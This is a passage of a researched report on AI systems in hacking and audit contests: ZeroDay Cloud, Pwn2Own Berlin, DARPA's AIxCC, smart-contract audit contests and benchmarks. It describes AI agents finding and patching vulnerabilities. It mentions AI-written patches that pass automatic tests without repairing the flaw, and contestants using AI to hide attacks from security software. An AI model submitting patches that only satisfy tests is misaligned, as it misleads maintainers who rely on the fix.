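Pwn2Own pays people to break into widely used software and devices. Its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), is a bug bounty program run by the security company Trend Micro. Entrants prepare an attack on a fully updated product, then have a limited time to demonstrate it live. The makers know which products are targets but not which flaws entrants have found. They have 90 days to release fixes before ZDI publishes the details.

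Hacking a commercial product in a contest is closer to a real attack than solving a CTF challenge is. The product may have no flaw to find, and it can have millions of lines of code, whereas a CTF challenge might be a 200-line encryption program. There is also no flag to confirm that a suspicious result is a vulnerability. Even a working attack can fail if the maker releases an update before the contest.

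Pwn2Own also differs from a real attack. Entrants choose their targets from a published list and don't have to find their way through an unfamiliar company network. They need a flaw that nobody else has used. If two entrants exploit the same one, ZDI calls it a collision and usually pays the second entrant less.

The Zero Day Initiative's published results are a poor source on AI use. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025) and *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Zero Day Initiative, 2026) list each entrant's target, flaws and prize, but not whether the entrant found the flaws by hand, with a chatbot or with a team of agents.

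### Xint Code at ZeroDay Cloud

The clearest AI success in a contest on real products came at ZeroDay Cloud, held in London in December 2025. Wiz, a cloud security company, organised it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Entrants had to take complete control of open-source software that cloud services depend on. They succeeded in 11 of 13 attempts and earned $320,000.

Xint Code, an AI tool from the security company Theori, won the contest with successful attacks on three databases: Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB. Theori's *Announcing Xint Code* (2025) describes this as "beating out every human team". The attempt-by-attempt results in Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* (2025) show a narrower lead:

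| Database | Successful entries | Successful entrants besides Xint Code |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | 5 | Yoni Sherez, Emil Lerner, Skateboarding Dog, Daniel Firer |
| PostgreSQL | 3 | Daniel Firer, Bugz Bunnies |
| MariaDB | 1 | none |

Xint Code earned $90,000, and Firer earned $60,000 for breaking two of the same databases. Xint Code earned the additional $30,000 by breaking MariaDB, which nobody else attempted on stage. Wiz's results do not list the tools the other entrants used, so some of the "human" teams may have relied on AI as well.

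Theori says its staff gave Xint Code each project's complete source code and that no people took part in the analysis. The demonstrations used the flaw the tool ranked highest in each report. If that account is accurate, the tool found the flaws autonomously, although people chose the targets. Theori did not say who turned the flaws into working attacks, a step that can take an expert considerable time.

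According to daily.dev's *AI finds 20-year-old bugs in PostgreSQL and MariaDB*, the maintainers of both databases released fixes, and one of the PostgreSQL flaws had been present since 2005. The fixes confirm that the tool found serious vulnerabilities in heavily used software. They don't confirm the claim that it worked without human guidance, which is harder for outsiders to check.

### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

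ZDI learned more about AI use at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026 because its parent company asked the contestants. Entrants demonstrated 47 previously unknown flaws and won $1,298,250. The targets included AI products such as the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, but that does not mean AI found the flaws.

Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) is by an employee who attended some of the private sessions in which contestants explained their attacks on AI products. All the contestants in those sessions had used a language model:

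- Nearly everyone used one for the technical paper that must accompany each entry, and teams that did not speak English found it useful for translation.
- Many used a coding agent to look for flaws, and everyone reported a high rate of false alarms at this stage.
- Some used AI mainly to develop the attack, including ways to hide it from security software.

None of them reported using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that few people had access to at the time. The Trend Micro employee thought the main benefit was speed, because an agent can read large amounts of code much faster than a person.

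A second Trend Micro report, about the whole event, found that most contestants had used AI agents but a few teams had worked entirely without AI. This differs slightly from the first account, but the two are compatible because their writers attended different sessions and neither covered every team. Both rely on what contestants told the organiser.

Neither account links particular uses of AI to particular results. DEVCORE, the winning team, earned $505,000, including $175,000 for a chain of four flaws that broke out of the protective sandbox in Microsoft's Edge browser, but the accounts don't show whether AI found any of the four.

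Several teams found similar flaws. Of the four that attacked Claude Code, two used flaws that other contestants had already found. Trend Micro attributes this to similar weaknesses that the coding agents inherit from the developer tools they depend on. That is simpler than another possible explanation, that teams relied on the same few models.

#### More entries than the contest could hold

Pwn2Own reached full capacity for the first time in its 19-year history. In Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026), Childs, ZDI's head of threat awareness, called the increase in entries the "direct result" of researchers using AI both to find flaws and to write the required registration documents. Almost 100 entries arrived in the last 72 hours before registration closed.

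The outlet also reported that submissions to ZDI had risen by 450% in a year. ZDI buys vulnerabilities all year, so contest entries may have grown by a different amount. Childs said ZDI now used AI agents to help sort submissions and filter out poor ones, leaving an analyst with 20 to examine instead of 1,000.

ZDI nevertheless turned away people with working attacks, so the official results understate what researchers had found. ZDI rejected more than 150 researchers, according to an unverified community count. One of them had an attack on the Firefox browser and instead reported the flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla's fix then disabled other contestants' Firefox entries before they could demonstrate them.

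## DARPA's contests between fully automated systems

The US military research agency DARPA has run two contests in which nobody could help the machines once play had begun. This avoids a problem that arises when people and AI agents share a score, as at DEF CON, where it is hard to tell which of them earned it. The first DARPA contest took place in 2016, before modern language models, and the second ended in August 2025.

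### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 American entrants registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge, an attack-and-defence contest, and seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas. DARPA gave them programs written for the contest, without the source code. Each system had to find flaws in these programs, attack its rivals' copies and repair its own. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records 96 rounds in about nine hours.

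Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), by the company's co-founder, describes the rules in detail. Each system's rivals received its repaired programs and could look for ways around the repairs. A system lost points if its repair slowed a program down or broke one of its functions, so it was sometimes better to leave a flaw in place.

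Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to find ones that crash it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would lead to a given part of the program. Fuzzing triggered 67% of the bugs Mayhem found, but often only after symbolic execution had reached the right part of the code.

Mayhem then played in the DEF CON CTF final against 14 human teams. DARPA's program manager, Mike Walker, had said that any result except last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, only 1,321 behind the team in 14th place, while the winner scored 113,555, according to the organisers, LegitBS (2016). Brumley reports that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

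### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Seven of the 42 teams that entered got through the August 2024 semifinal. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the final and was written partly by organisers and members of three finalist teams.

The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. The scored part of the final had 48 challenges from 24 projects, with 63 planted flaws (40 in C code and 23 in Java). In 16 challenges, a system had to search the whole project. In the other 32, it received a recent change to the code and had to find any flaw the change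 introduced.

The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. During the rounds, the systems' internet access was limited to approved models and the resources needed to build the software, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper. Three unscored practice rounds had given the teams a chance to fix problems.

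A system could submit four kinds of work:

| Submission | What it had to contain | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | An input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A code change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | A verdict on whether a code scanner's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Proofs, patches and assessments that belong to the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

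Except for bundles, submissions lost value over time, falling to half by the deadline. A system earned 8 points for submitting a proof and a patch for one flaw immediately, but only 4 for submitting them at the last minute. Systems could lose points for bundles that wrongly linked a flaw and a fix, because such mistakes waste a developer's time.

Wrong submissions also reduced a system's total for the challenge. The penalty was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%, so a few wrong guesses had little effect, but the penalty grew quickly as they accumulated.

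In the semifinal, a system had to trigger a flaw itself before it could earn points for a patch. In the final, the organisers tested every patch against the proofs from all teams. The change let systems earn points for repairing flaws they could not trigger, and it exposed patches that blocked only one way of triggering a flaw.

### How the finalists combined fuzzing with language models

All seven finalists used fuzzing, which still works well for finding memory errors in C. But random changes to an input rarely produce one that passes strict checks. If a program accepts only valid compressed files, for example, it rejects almost every altered file before the flawed code can run.

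Six teams therefore had language models read the code and write small Python scripts that generate suitable inputs, which the fuzzer then altered further. Five also had agents create proofs directly. Each agent studied suspicious code, wrote an input, tested it, and used the result to improve the next attempt. All five teams passed the agents' inputs, including failed ones, to the fuzzer, because an input that almost works is a good starting point for random changes.

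Once a system had a proof, a language model examined the crash and wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the program, checked that the proof no longer worked and, in all but one case, ran the project's own tests. If any step failed, the model tried again using the error.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, combined as many of these methods as it could, running several independent bug finders and eight patching agents. Its leader, Taesoo Kim, told The Record (*DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition at DEF CON*, 2025) that giving up on traditional tools was "not the way to go".

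Theori, the company behind Xint Code, relied more on language models. Its system, RoboDuck, started with a list of suspected flaws from models and a tool that analyses code without running it. A model then filtered the list, using the probabilities it assigned to its answers as a measure of confidence. For the remaining suspected flaws, one agent looked for an input that reached the suspicious code, and another tried to trigger the flaw.

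RoboDuck could also patch a suspected flaw without a proof. Because this was risky, it waited at least 45 minutes before doing so and factored in how well its proof-based patches had performed.

### What the final round found

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal, and DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task.

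DARPA has published two sets of percentages for these results. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, its program manager Carney said that 77% of 70 planted flaws were found and 61% were patched. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86% and 68%. According to an editor's note on that page, the competition's administrator later corrected the number of planted flaws to 63. The 86% and 68% are therefore the figures to use, although the 77% still appears in The Record's report and in an article by the ACTION AI Institute.

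DARPA's page also mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified". The systems patched 68% of all planted flaws (43 of 63) and 80% of those they found (43 of 54). In the semifinal, they had found 37% and patched 25% of the 59 planted flaws.

These results are combined across systems, so they overstate what any one system could do. The numbers of correct submissions below follow from the totals and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report.

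| Team | Final score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Share of patches correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 84% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 79% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 32% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 23% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 75% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Theori would have come second without the accuracy penalties, which cost it 16.3 points. Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's wrong patches to bursts of submissions on one or two challenges, probably because it generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

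#### Crashes and the ranking

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped gaining points about halfway through the final, probably because of a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission code cost the team most of its patch points, so it finished sixth despite submitting 41 correct proofs. Even Team Atlanta's system failed on every Java challenge from one project without reporting an error.

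The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which way of using language models works best. It does show that a large part of the task was keeping a system running unattended for six days.

#### How much the language models added

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the flaws ordinary fuzzing could find without a language model. They ran it three times on the parts of each project known to contain flaws, and it found 34 of the 63. It did much better in C (30 of 40) than in Java (4 of 23), where inputs often have to follow complicated formats.

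The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed. For 15 of these, they had received a specific code change to examine, which suggests that language models helped most when the search was narrowed to particular code. The comparison is approximate, since a longer run or a different fuzzer might have found more. Even so, older methods could almost certainly have found over half of the planted flaws, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

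#### Patches that pass the tests

A patch can stop a crash without repairing the flaw. The organisers therefore checked submitted patches by hand after the contest, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Team Atlanta's patching agents.

Zhang and colleagues measured the problem separately with two coding agents, one of them Anthropic's Claude Code, and gave both working proofs of the planted flaws. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, human reviewers rejected 38% from Claude Code and 46% from the other agent. Some of the rejected patches only limited how often a faulty loop could run, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two leading teams' patches were wrong less often, at 16% and 21%.

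Newer models still have this weakness. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex real vulnerabilities in 2026. Both models rarely fixed a vulnerability completely without changing the rest of the program's behaviour. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the models would probably do better on typical flaws.

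#### Real flaws

Because the projects were real, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these flaws in August 2025, 12 in Java code and six in C code, along with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, and the systems had patched 12 of them.

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that handled the disclosures, puts the number of real flaws at 27 (Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*). Engineers reproduced all 27 before contacting any maintainers, but some were not vulnerabilities by the projects' own standards. Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, tells its users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so an input that only causes an error does not count as a vulnerability. The systems could not earn points by checking such rules. The 18 to 27 real flaws are best read as confirmed bugs, an unknown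 share of which were security problems.

### What the contest isolates and what it leaves out

AIxCC measured autonomous work more strictly than any bug bounty record can. People built the systems beforehand and the organisers chose the targets, but nobody steered a run or, as XBOW's staff did on HackerOne, discarded false alarms before submission. All teams had the same targets, time and spending limits. The organisers also knew which flaws they had planted, so they could count the ones that every system missed, which is impossible on a bounty platform.

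The organisers' preparation made the task easier than finding vulnerabilities in ordinary software. They supplied source code that was ready to compile, along with harnesses, which are small programs that feed test inputs into a chosen part of a project. They did not score five challenges that lacked harnesses. Teams also knew that most challenges contained at least one flaw, although at least eight had no planted flaws.

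In AIxCC, a proof that a flaw existed only had to make a program misbehave in a test environment. Systems didn't have to break into a running service, get past a login or firewall, or turn a crash into control of a machine. The 2016 contest, by contrast, included attacks on opponents' programs. AIxCC also left out flaws in business rules, since breaking one rarely causes a crash. It had no human contestants, so its results don't show whether the systems did better than experts would have with the same code and six days.

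### What the systems have found since

All seven teams published their systems as open-source software, but few outsiders could use them at first. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that closed after the final. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) described all seven as largely unusable outside their original teams, although some teams had released versions that run on a single computer.

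Chin and colleagues built a common framework, called OSS-CRS, and moved Team Atlanta's three bug finders into it. They ran these on one machine for up to 24 hours per project and found ten new bugs in eight projects. By publication, maintainers had fixed three of the bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded to the other six. The Open Source Security Foundation took over hosting the framework in April (Diecks 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). By August the framework included components from every finalist, according to the programme of the security workshop WOOT '26.

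DARPA also offered the finalists $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000 of the money, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Woeste gives more recent totals for three teams, which probably overlap with the 83:

- Fuzzing Brain found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers confirmed 43 and fixed 36.
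- Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects using OSS-CRS. Maintainers fixed nine and confirmed another eight.
- 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten in other software.

Maintainers had confirmed a little over two thirds of the first two teams' findings. The rest may still be awaiting an answer, so the unconfirmed share isn't a false alarm rate. These runs may also have been less autonomous than the contest. Chin and colleagues, for instance, reviewed every patch themselves before sending it.

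Theori's best-known discovery since the final is Copy Fail, a flaw that had let ordinary users take full control of Linux computers since 2017. Theori (2026) announced that Xint Code had identified the flaw in an hour. Hackread's *9-Year-Old Linux Kernel Vulnerability “Copy Fail” Enables Full Root Access* adds that the tool started from a lead provided by Theori researcher Taeyang Lee, so the discovery was AI-assisted rather than autonomous. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a larger, autonomous run that validated 948 Linux flaws and drafted patches for them.

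The operators of power, water and health systems, whose software the contest was meant to protect, have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had agreements with "fewer than five" operators. Some operators did not see how the tools would work on their equipment, and others were interested but could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, but it had to build an entirely new system because their source code is often unavailable.

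## Bots and AI auditors in smart contract audit contests

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and usually controls money. It might hold a lending service's deposits and release them when a borrower meets certain conditions. Smart contracts secure more than $100 billion in crypto assets, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). A thief who finds a flaw can sometimes empty a contract within minutes, and victims often cannot reverse the payment. Many developers therefore hire auditors to examine the code before launch. Others hold an audit contest, in which many auditors search the same code for a fixed period and share a prize pool.

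Unlike DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, audit contests are open to people as well as AI systems, and any flaws are the developers' own mistakes. Few AI results are public, and most of those come from companies that sell AI auditing tools.

### How an audit contest works

On Code4rena, the platform that introduced the format, a client sets the prize pool and opens its code to registered auditors, usually for one to three weeks. More than 100 people take part in an average contest. A judge then decides which submissions are valid, how severe each flaw is and which submissions are duplicates. The client and the auditors normally have 48 hours to comment before the judge makes a final decision. Code4rena then pays the awards and publishes a report, usually along with all the submissions.

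For example, Code4rena (2026) reported that auditors in a contest on the Olas project in January and February 2026 examined 40 contracts and found 11 high-severity and 12 medium-severity flaws.

A bug bounty program normally pays only the first person to report a flaw. An audit contest also pays entrants who report the same flaw independently, but each gets less. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) describes the general principle as paying by severity and uniqueness. Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, two findings are duplicates if a reasonable fix for their root cause would stop both.

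#### What a duplicate is worth

In Code4rena's formula, a high-severity flaw starts with 10 shares of the prize pool and a medium one with 3. If *n* entrants report the same flaw, each of them receives:

starting shares × 0.9^(*n*−1) ÷ *n*

Dividing by *n* splits the reward equally, and the other factor cuts it by a further 10% for every additional entrant. The report that the judge selects for publication earns 30% more. Code4rena's *Historical info* gives the awards from a contest on a project called Numoen, in which one share was worth about $1,355:

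| Entrants who reported the same medium flaw | Selected report | Each other report with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,285 | none |
| 2 | $2,378 | $1,829 |
| 3 | $1,427 | $1,098 |
| 5 | $693 | $533 |

If 20 entrants ran the same AI tool and all reported a medium-severity flaw it found, the selected report would earn about $36 and the others about $27 each, at the same value per share. Together they would receive roughly $560, about a tenth of what a single finder earned.

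The prize pool is fixed, so when a flaw pays less because many entrants found it, the difference goes to those who found rarer flaws. An auditor who only runs a popular tool will earn little, even if every report is valid. This matters when interpreting an AI system's winnings, which depend heavily on whether it found flaws that others missed. A system that found many real but obvious flaws could earn almost nothing.

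### Code4rena's bot races

Code4rena used to handle automated findings separately, through a bot race in the first hour of each contest. Teams that had passed a qualifying race competed to produce the best report with automated tools. Code4rena set aside up to 10% of each prize pool for the race.

Code4rena shared the winning report with all auditors within 24 hours of the contest's start. Everything the best tools had found was then out of scope, so reporting it earned nothing. Code4rena wanted to avoid paying 100 people for the same simple flaw and to let auditors concentrate on what the tools had missed.

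The rule could also exclude a person's finding that described a more serious attack than the bot's. Judges had to assume that the client would fix each bot finding sensibly, and they treated a person's finding as a duplicate if that fix would also have removed the flaw.

The developers of *coypu*, an open-source analyser for the races, objected that the format discouraged people from sharing their tools. Only the results became public, and a team that published its analyser would have helped its rivals. Projects that never held a contest would therefore not benefit from the better tools.

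Code4rena paused its bot races on April 30, 2024, and its documentation now lists them as deprecated. The races are a poor guide to what AI auditors can do, because Code4rena intended them mainly to encourage static analysers, which examine code for suspicious patterns without running it.

A similar arrangement returned with V12, an AI auditor made by Zellic, the security company that bought Code4rena in 2024. Zellic announced that anything V12 found would be out of scope in Code4rena's contests and bug bounties, partly to deter AI spam. Any qualified team in a bot race could help set the baseline people had to beat, but under the new plan Zellic's own product would set it.

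Zellic also stopped charging clients a platform fee for contests, explaining that it made its money from private audits and used Code4rena to find talented auditors. Code4rena nevertheless announced in May 2026 that it would close. TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision* reports that Immunefi, a bug bounty platform for crypto projects, offered to take on Code4rena's bounty customers. AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* reports that Immunefi was also taking on Code4rena's researchers.

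### AI auditors in live contests

#### V12

V12 combines language models with static analysis. In 2025 Zellic entered it in six contests on three other platforms: Cantina, Sherlock and HackenProof. It avoided Code4rena because of the conflict of interest and because it had already run V12 on many of the projects there. V12 submitted 25 findings:

| Outcome | Findings |
|---|---|
| High severity | 2 |
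| Medium severity | 2 |
| Low severity | 4 |
| Informational | 9 |
| Out of scope | 2 |
| Rejected for formatting errors | 3 |
| Not accounted for in Zellic's figures | 3 |

Judges rated four of V12's 25 findings (16%) as medium or high severity. Zellic believes another three would have been rated high without formatting errors, which would raise the share to 28%. The company's staff only reformatted the reports and did not appeal any ratings, although human entrants typically do. Zellic therefore considers V12's discoveries autonomous.

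Multiple researchers found each of the two high-severity flaws. In one Cantina contest, 69 of 323 researchers reported the same flaw as V12, and in another, 15 did. Under Code4rena's formula and at Numoen's share value, each finder would have earned about 13 cents for the first flaw and about $174 for the second, though Cantina may divide its prizes differently. Still, nearly 80% of the researchers in the first contest did not report the flaw, so V12 did better on it than most of the field.

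V12 placed fifth out of 50 on the leaderboard of a HackenProof contest by finding one medium-severity flaw. When a contest has few flaws to find, a single finding can greatly affect a participant's rank.

Zellic claims that V12 is at least as good as most junior auditors and some auditing firms, but concedes that the best human auditors are still far better. About 70% of the bugs in its records of more than 1,000 audits were coding mistakes, which language models are good at spotting. Zellic and HackerOne's chief executive both consider the models weaker at finding flaws in a project's design or business logic.

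#### Octane in the Fusaka contest

A person and an AI system working together achieved the strongest documented placing. In September 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) announced an audit contest on Sherlock for Fusaka, an upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain. The targets included the programs that run the network, so the contest was not mainly a test of smart contracts.

Octane, which sells AI security tools, entered with a researcher known as Guhu, who reviewed the suspected flaws its AI found. They came fourth and won $70,633, according to DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers ‘high-severity’ bug in Ethereum software*. They submitted 17 issues, 16 of which the developers fixed. Octane counted nine as severe and believed nobody else had reported six of those.

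Under the rules in the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition*, the prize pool could reach $2 million but would shrink to $50,000 if entrants found only low-severity flaws. Octane's prize alone exceeded $50,000, so judges must have accepted at least one flaw above low severity, though not necessarily one of Octane's.

Octane also received another $50,000 from the Foundation's bug bounty program for reporting a high-severity flaw in Nethermind, one of the programs that run Ethereum. Nearly 40% of Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm transactions, use Nethermind. An attacker could have used the flaw to make them miss their turns to add new transactions to the blockchain.

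Developers fixed 94% of Octane's submissions, while judges rated only 32% of V12's as low severity or above. Guhu's review probably explains part of the difference, but the contests covered different software, and a developer may fix something that a judge would call informational. As with XBOW's reports, the result doesn't show how well the AI would have done without human review.

#### A general-purpose agent without special tools

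Cecuro (2026), another company that sells AI audits, tested Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the Opus 4.6 model, on three live Sherlock and Code4rena contests. Five agents produced 93 findings, and Cecuro judged none of them valid.

The result needs independent confirmation because it supports Cecuro's argument for buying a specialised product. The agents had no custom tools or specialised instructions, and a skilled auditor would have set them up better and filtered their output. The test is still a useful warning about what an inexperienced entrant could submit after simply asking an agent to look for flaws.

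#### What a placing means

The strength of the competition varies from contest to contest. In 2024 Runtime Verification, an auditing company, counted ten contests running at once on the five main platforms. The best auditors could not examine all ten projects properly, and people in the field worried that some contests would attract only junior researchers. Fifth place in such a contest would be much less impressive than in one with leading auditors.

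As with CTFs, poor results may go unpublished. V12's six contests and Octane's fourth place show that AI auditors can find flaws that judges and developers accept, but these results are too few to show how an AI auditor would usually rank. No result in this section shows an autonomous system finishing ahead of every human team.

### Benchmarks built from past contests

Past contests also offer a quick way to test AI systems, because their reports list flaws that judges have already accepted. OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released the best-known benchmark of this kind, EVMbench, in February 2026. It tests whether an agent can detect, repair and exploit flaws from 40 past audits. The benchmark has 117 flaws according to OpenAI's announcement and 120 in another version. The best agent at launch detected 45.6% of the flaws.

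By April, Cecuro claimed that its system detected 87.7%, Mahasenan (2026), in *AI Audit Benchmark Shows Major Gap in Smart Contract Security*, reported. Ackee's *Wake Arena*, published by the maker of the AI auditor of that name, gives results for a different set of 94 high-severity flaws from Code4rena and Sherlock:

| System | Flaws detected | Share of 94 |
|---|---|---|
| Wake Arena 3.1 (March 2026) | 63 | 67.0% |
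| Wake Arena 3.0 (November 2025) | 43 | 45.7% |
| V12 | 41 | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting | 41 | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 without special tools | 24 | 25.5% |

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 matched a specialised product, V12, and Wake Arena found 20 more flaws after four months of development. Wake Arena 3.1 detected 63 flaws, 49 of which were found by more than one agent. If independent AI tools overlap as much, many of the flaws they find in a live contest will earn little under a formula like Code4rena's.

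As with old CTF challenges, models may have seen the answers in training, so these tests probably overstate what the same systems would find in new code. The smart contract auditing company OpenZeppelin (2026) pointed out that EVMbench draws mainly on public contests from 2024 and 2025. The benchmark makes it harder for an agent to look up the answers during a test, but it doesn't address answers seen in training. Ackee acknowledges the same problem with its own test.

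If a model remembers 30 of a benchmark's 100 flaws from published reports and can work out 40% of the other 70, it will score 58%, although it would find only 40% of the flaws in unfamiliar code. Nobody has published how many EVMbench answers each model remembers, so the scores cannot be corrected for memorization.

A detection rate also leaves out false alarms. An agent that detects 60 of 94 flaws gets the same rate whether it reports 40 other problems that don't exist or 4,000. In a live contest, each false alarm takes up a judge's time and can lead to a penalty for the entrant. Leaving out false alarms helps explain how general-purpose models can detect a fair share of known flaws in a benchmark while Cecuro found no valid reports among Claude Code's 93.

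The trading firm Wintermute encountered the problem of memorized answers in its Alpha Challenge, a live competition based on real incidents from blockchain history. These incidents increasingly appear in the training data of newer models. *The arena closes. The challenge stays open* (2026) announced that Wintermute was ending the public leaderboard but keeping the problems available for practice. The company had concluded that, by the end of 2025, AI models could solve enough of the challenges that a high rank no longer proved a person's skill.

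The scores above date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer models will probably detect more vulnerabilities. Higher scores would not remove either problem, since the newer models' training data may also include more of the published reports.

### AI reports on crypto bounty platforms

Crypto projects also run bug bounty programs for software already in use, and their platforms received AI-written reports early. Immunefi had banned 15 reports written with ChatGPT by January 2023, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto White Hat Platform Immunefi Banned 15 ChatGPT-Generated Bug Reports. Here's Why* (2023).

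In mid-2025 Immunefi still banned all AI-generated reports. Its current *Rules* ban them only if they lack the required information about a flaw's impact. The rules also prohibit both people and AI systems from testing live contracts.

Immunefi received 136% more submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according to Cointelegraph figures repeated in CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026). HackerOne reported a similar annual rise of 130% for the third quarter. The crypto trading service 1inch received 1,055 reports through its six HackenProof programs in the first half of 2026, about 40 a week. These figures count all submissions, so they don't show how many came from AI or how many were valid.

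#### Automated triage

The platforms have responded by using AI themselves. Immunefi uses AI agents alongside human reviewers to filter and rank reports, according to its *Where 92% of Web3's Critical Bugs Are Reported*. It has also released a tool that warns researchers about likely duplicates before they submit.

CoinLab reported that by November 2026 HackenProof was triaging 70% of submissions without human involvement and aimed to reach 85% by the end of the year. The 70% figure doesn't show how often the automated verdicts are right. Closing obvious spam is much easier than recognising a new and subtle flaw, so the remaining 30% may include most of the difficult decisions.

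Clients can also automate report triage. HackenProof's *AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage* describes open-source software that connects an AI assistant to a client's reports. The assistant can check whether a report is in scope, search for duplicates and draft a decision.

To improve the reports it receives, the Ethereum Foundation includes instructions for AI agents on its bounty program's submission page. The instructions cover which software is in scope, what proof is needed and which checks to perform before treating a suspected flaw as real. The foundation does not accept purely informational findings.

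#### Fees for submitting a report

Some crypto bug bounty programs now charge researchers to submit reports. Immunefi offers pay-to-submit pricing to keep out spam. Cointelegraph reports that since October 2026, the bounty program for Firedancer, software for running the Solana blockchain, has required researchers to destroy one SOL (Solana's currency) for each report that seeks a bounty.

One SOL was worth about $71 in late November. At that price, a researcher whose reports are valid half the time would spend about $142 per valid report, while someone who submits unchecked AI output and is right once in 100 attempts would spend about $7,100. The fee gives submitters a reason to check their findings first, but it could also deter a newcomer who has found a real flaw and is unsure whether the program will accept it.

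## Counting the vulnerabilities credited to AI in public advisories

No organisation keeps an official count of the publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that AI systems found. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026), from a company that sells tools for managing open-source software, put the number of CVE records credited to AI at 60 to 65 in late April. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from a company that sells vulnerability data, put it at 1,061 for the first half of the year. New discoveries explain some of that gap, but the two companies also used different sources and criteria.

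### Why there is no official count

CVE records have an optional credits field, but Syed found it empty in more than half of a large sample, including every Linux record. Searching this field for AI credits would therefore probably miss most of the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI's system validated, even if all of them received CVE numbers.

Even when people fill in the credit field, they sometimes leave out the AI tool. One record from April 2026 describes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library, that let attackers forge certificates. It credits "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic". A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributed the discovery to the company's Mythos Preview model.

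The number of records also differs from the number of bugs. Mozilla often groups many memory errors in Firefox under one CVE number, while at least four of Anthropic's published findings have two CVE numbers each. Anthropic also reported that some maintainers had patched its findings without publishing an advisory, so it had to search for those fixes itself, using Claude.

Adding up companies' own totals can also count the same flaw more than once, because two companies can claim it. One OpenSSL record credits two researchers from AISLE, a security startup, and one from Anthropic. According to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026), Wiz found a flaw in the programming language PHP using its own tool, a Google model and an OpenAI model, and at least one other security firm also reported it. A tally that groups flaws by AI developer could count that one several times.

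### VulnCheck's search for Anthropic's name

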